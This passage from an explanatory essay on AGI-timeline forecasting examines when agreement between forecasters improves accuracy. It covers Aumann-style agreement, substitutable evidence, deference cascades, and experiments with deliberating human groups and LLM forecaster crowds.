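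More usefully, the table shows where Ana and Ben still disagree. Ana thinks her judgement deserves 70% of the weight, and Ben thinks Ana's judgement deserves 30%. They can't both be right, whatever happens in 2035. Ana is relying on the record on benchmarks and Ben on the record on adoption, so they can now argue about which record matters more for remote work. They could also agree in advance to change the weights after the next round of results. Each can also check whether they would accept the other's reason if it favoured them, the standard of fairness that Cowen and Hanson proposed for John and Mary.

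Some forecasters already publish part of their reasoning. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which task length corresponds to the milestone, or whether any does. Readers can check much of the reasoning behind Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates, but they still can't tell how much weight either gives to Erdil's view or the superforecasters', or why he doesn't give them more.

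Greenblatt's difficulty remains, since someone who has talked to many people about AGI may be unable to separate their own view from everyone else's. But a forecaster can separate the two for the next conversation by writing down a probability before and after it. The change gives the weight of advice, as in the psychologists' experiments. If Kokotajlo and Erdil did this each time they met and their probabilities never changed, readers would know that neither was giving the other any weight and could ask why.

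## Would agreement make the forecasts more accurate?

If Kokotajlo and Erdil each gave the other's view some weight, their forecasts would move closer together, but Aumann's theorem does not imply that the new forecasts would be more accurate. Two ideal reasoners can agree, and know that they agree, and still leave most of their evidence unused.

### Agreement that ignores the evidence

In the simplest case, the two private coins, Ana and Ben both say there is a 50% chance that the coins match, and they would learn nothing by repeating it. Under the squared penalty, the penalty for that forecast is 0.25. If they told each other how their coins landed, both would know whether the coins match, and the penalty would be zero.

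Something similar could happen with AGI. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2035 is 60% if AI companies have bought the kind of training data their systems lack, and 20% if they have bought the wrong kind. Ana knows whether the systems lack data on office work or laboratory work, and Ben knows which of the two the companies bought. Neither fact alone changes the odds, so both estimate 40%. Their agreement might reassure readers, even though both would move to 60% or 20% as soon as they shared what they know.

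In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) found a condition that rules out such cases. Two people's evidence is "substitutable" if each person's evidence lowers the expected penalty by less for someone who already has the other's. The coins are the opposite, complements, because Ben's coin doesn't lower the expected penalty at all for an onlooker who has seen neither coin, but lowers it by 0.25 for Ana.

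Two studies of the same question are usually substitutes, meaning that each improves a forecast less once the forecaster has the other. Suppose the probability of AGI by 2035 starts at 50%, and Ana and Ben have each read a different study that points to the correct answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. One study lowers the expected penalty by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. Adding the other lowers it by only about 0.04 more, to about 0.12.

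The condition must hold at the start and at every stage a conversation could reach. If it does, two people with a common prior who agree exactly already hold the probability they would reach by pooling everything they know, however little they have said. The guarantee is much weaker for people who only nearly agree. It becomes informative only when the typical gap between them is below about 0.8 percentage points, so it can't cover forecasters who round to the nearest 5%. This is a worst-case limit, and real conversations may do much better. Collina and colleagues use a looser condition, which the coins also fail. It requires that whenever the combined evidence would improve on a constant guess, one person's evidence alone would improve on it at least a little.

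AGI forecasters probably have both substitutable and complementary evidence. Two surveys of how much AI speeds up programmers are substitutes, while evidence about separate steps towards AGI can be complementary. Suppose AGI by 2035 requires both automated AI research and a later advance from research to everything else, each with an independent 50% chance. Learning whether one step will succeed lowers the expected penalty by about 0.06, and then learning about the other lowers it by 0.125. Exchanging probabilities still works in this example. If Ana knows about one step, she will say either 0% or 50%, and Ben can tell from her answer whether that step will succeed. Complementary evidence can therefore lead to a misleading agreement, but it doesn't always.

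In this theorem, "accurate" means close to what the combined evidence supports. If Ana and Ben have read only the same flawed report, they agree immediately, and their forecasts are perfectly accurate in this sense even though both are wrong.

### How bad can an agreed answer be?

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* gives a more extreme version of the coin example. In a simple form, Ana and Ben each receive a secret number from 0 to 99 and must name the last two digits of the sum. They win a prize if they are right, and a very slightly larger one if the right answer is 00. Given their own numbers, each thinks all 100 answers are equally likely, so the tiny bonus leads both to recommend 00. They agree immediately and never change their answer, but they are right only 1% of the time. If they told each other their numbers, they would always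 be right. With three people, who must do this for the first and second numbers and also for the second and third, the agreed answer is right once in 10,000 times.

The same paper proves that agreement can't do this badly on simple problems. Once two people agree and no further exchange of recommendations could change their answer, that answer is worth at least 1/√k of the best achievable one, where k is the number of separate cases the best conversation would have to distinguish. The coin problem has four cases, so the agreed answer is worth at least half the maximum, and guessing "match" is right half the time. The secret-number problem has 10,000 cases, so the bound guarantees only 1% of the maximum.

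People who agree can also both change their minds without any outside news. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a number from 1 to 100, the numbers are never more than one apart, and in each round both say whether they think the numbers are equal. To each player, equal numbers are a little less likely than unequal ones unless the player's own number is at an end of the range. If both have 20, both say "different" for 19 rounds. Each of those rounds rules out the numbers at the two ends of the remaining range, so in the 20th round both switch to "same". They could have found the answer immediately by saying whether their numbers were odd or even.

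Forecasters who agree can't be very far from the best answer their evidence allows if AGI timelines depend on a handful of facts, such as whether uplift is growing exponentially. But this guarantee is nearly useless if timelines depend on thousands of details scattered among people at different companies.

### Five forecasters and one report

Agreement also misleads when it comes from a deference cascade, because readers count copied forecasts as new evidence.

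Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance. A careful analysis would point to an early date 60% of the time if AGI is coming by then, and 20% of the time if it is not, so one analysis that points to an early date triples the reader's odds. Now suppose five forecasters announce an early date. They may have done five separate analyses, or they may all have copied one report.

| What the reader thinks of the five | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
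|---|---|
| They certainly worked independently | 98% |
| 10% chance that they all copied one report | 62% |
| 50% chance that they all copied one report | 46% |
| They certainly all copied one report | 43% |

Even a slight suspicion that analysts copied each other removes most of the effect of their agreement, because copying makes unanimity likely. If AGI were coming by 2035, five independent analysts would all point to an early date only 8% of the time, while five who copied one report would always agree.

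Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes the same problem with medical tests. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test is ten times as likely to come up positive for people who have it as for people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. Five independent positive results would raise it to 99%, but if a single cause makes all five tests wrong together, the probability should stay near 1%.

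In a cascade, whoever wrote the original report may see five people agreeing and become more confident, although none of them has added any evidence. If the report contains a mistake, nobody has done the independent work that might reveal it. AGI forecasting is vulnerable to this, since the 2022 survey found that readers deferred to the same few people.

### What readers gain and lose from independent impressions

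Greenblatt and some others therefore publish figures close to their independent impressions. How much this helps depends on how readers use the figures. Suppose five forecasters make independent errors, typically of 20 percentage points each.

| What the forecasters publish | Typical error if the reader follows one of them | Typical error if the reader averages all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent impressions | 20 points | 9 points |
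| Views that give half the weight to the average of the other four | 11 points | 9 points |
| Views in which four of them give half the weight to the fifth | 14 points (for one of the four) | 13 points |

If a forecaster publishes an independent impression, a reader who follows only that forecaster gets a much worse estimate than the forecaster could have given. Independent impressions help a reader who averages several forecasts if everyone would otherwise defer to one star forecaster. Deference that is spread evenly doesn't make the average less accurate, but it hides the uncertainty. In the second row, the published figures differ from each other by only three-eighths as much as the independent ones, although their average is no more accurate. Forecasters can avoid these losses by publishing both their independent impression and the estimate they reach after deferring, if they can separate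 the two.

Independent impressions are not fully independent either, since forecasters read many of the same papers. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao et al., 2026) derives a formula for this. If public and private evidence contribute equally to each person's error, the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the five forecasters would then have a typical error of about 15 points, not 9, and adding more forecasters would not bring it below 14.

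A less accurate outsider can therefore improve a forecast more than another expert of the same kind can. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes this point about AI forecasters. Suppose Ana's typical error is 20 points. If she averages her forecast with that of an equally accurate colleague whose errors have a 0.9 correlation with hers, the typical error falls only to 19.5 points. If she instead averages it with the forecast of someone whose typical error is 25 points but whose errors are uncorrelated with hers, it falls to 16. By this reasoning, Kokotajlo has more to gain from Erdil's forecast than from that of another member of the AI Futures Project, even if he thinks Erdil is the worse forecaster.

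### Exchanging numbers and exchanging reasons

Averaging two different forecasts gives a lower penalty than the two forecasts get on average, whoever is right. Ana's 50% and Ben's 10% average to 30%. If AGI arrives by 2035, their penalties are 0.25 and 0.81, which average 0.53, while the 30% forecast gets 0.49. If it does not arrive, their penalties average 0.13 and the 30% forecast gets 0.09. The difference is 0.04 in both cases, which is the square of half the gap between their forecasts. One of the two will still beat the 30% forecast, but nobody knows which in advance.

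Readers can take this average themselves, so they gain nothing if Ana and Ben merely agree to meet in the middle. Averaging the probabilities for each period is better than averaging the median dates. Say Ana gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and 20% between 2031 and 2040, while Ben gives 10% and 20%. A compromise date of 2035 would suggest that AGI is likely in that second period, but both give it only a 20% chance.

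Agreement can improve accuracy if it comes from exchanging reasons. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), a live crowd became more accurate when it split into small groups that talked. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues, 2026), 125 groups of four answered general-knowledge questions in chatrooms. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on the study's scale, compared with 1.18 for the averages of their members' initial guesses.

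Recordings of the chats suggest why. Some groups combined their initial numbers, while others built a new estimate from parts, as one might estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower by comparing it to a building with 100 floors of 3.5 metres each. Groups that built new estimates did better, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2). In a second experiment with 240 people, groups told to break the problem into parts beat groups told to combine their guesses, which is better evidence that the method itself helps. The AI Futures Project's calculation from uplift and doubling times also builds an estimate from parts.

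Researchers can run closer tests with AI systems, because they can control exactly what each forecaster knows. Li and colleagues gave three copies of one model 375 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. All three copies saw the same half of the documents on each question, and the researchers divided the rest among them.

| What the three copies exchanged | Average squared penalty |
|---|---|
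| Nothing | 0.206 |
| Probabilities only | 0.211 |
| Probabilities and reasons | 0.178 |
| Probabilities and reasons, with another round of discussion | 0.196 |

Exchanging probabilities alone did not help. Ideal reasoners can infer evidence from each other's numbers, but these models evidently could not, and the weight-of-advice experiments suggest that people don't do it well either. When all three copies saw every document, exchanging reasons helped less, with a penalty of 0.193.

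Other tests also found that forecasters must differ in some way to gain accuracy from sharing forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) let three different leading models read each other's forecasts and reasons on 202 Metaculus questions. Log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, fell by about 4%. Three copies of the same model gained nothing, even when each had different information. But that information didn't improve the models' individual forecasts either.

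Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models from different companies forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. The forecasts the models agreed on after discussion were more accurate than the average of their independent forecasts in 31 of the 44 cases. They were also about as accurate as betting market prices, although the models had no information about the previous year's football. In a separate task, estimating the number of disks in a jar, the models' estimates improved when they saw each other's numbers and improved more when they talked.

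Google's model alone still beat the group on both the football and the disks, but it did worse than the group at judging scientific papers, where Anthropic's model was best. Discussion is therefore most useful to people who can't tell in advance who the best forecaster is. AGI forecasters can't tell, because the track records on resolved questions are short and give different results for benchmarks and for economic effects.

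These studies measured accuracy on questions whose answers the researchers could check. For AGI, discussion could produce an agreed date without anyone knowing for years whether it was an improvement. Pressing for agreement can also make judgements worse. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that when a strong model sought consensus with a weaker one, it gave up correct judgements too early. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the extra round of discussion erased more than half of the gain from exchanging reasons. They attribute this to the models moving towards a consensus after they had shared most of their private evidence.
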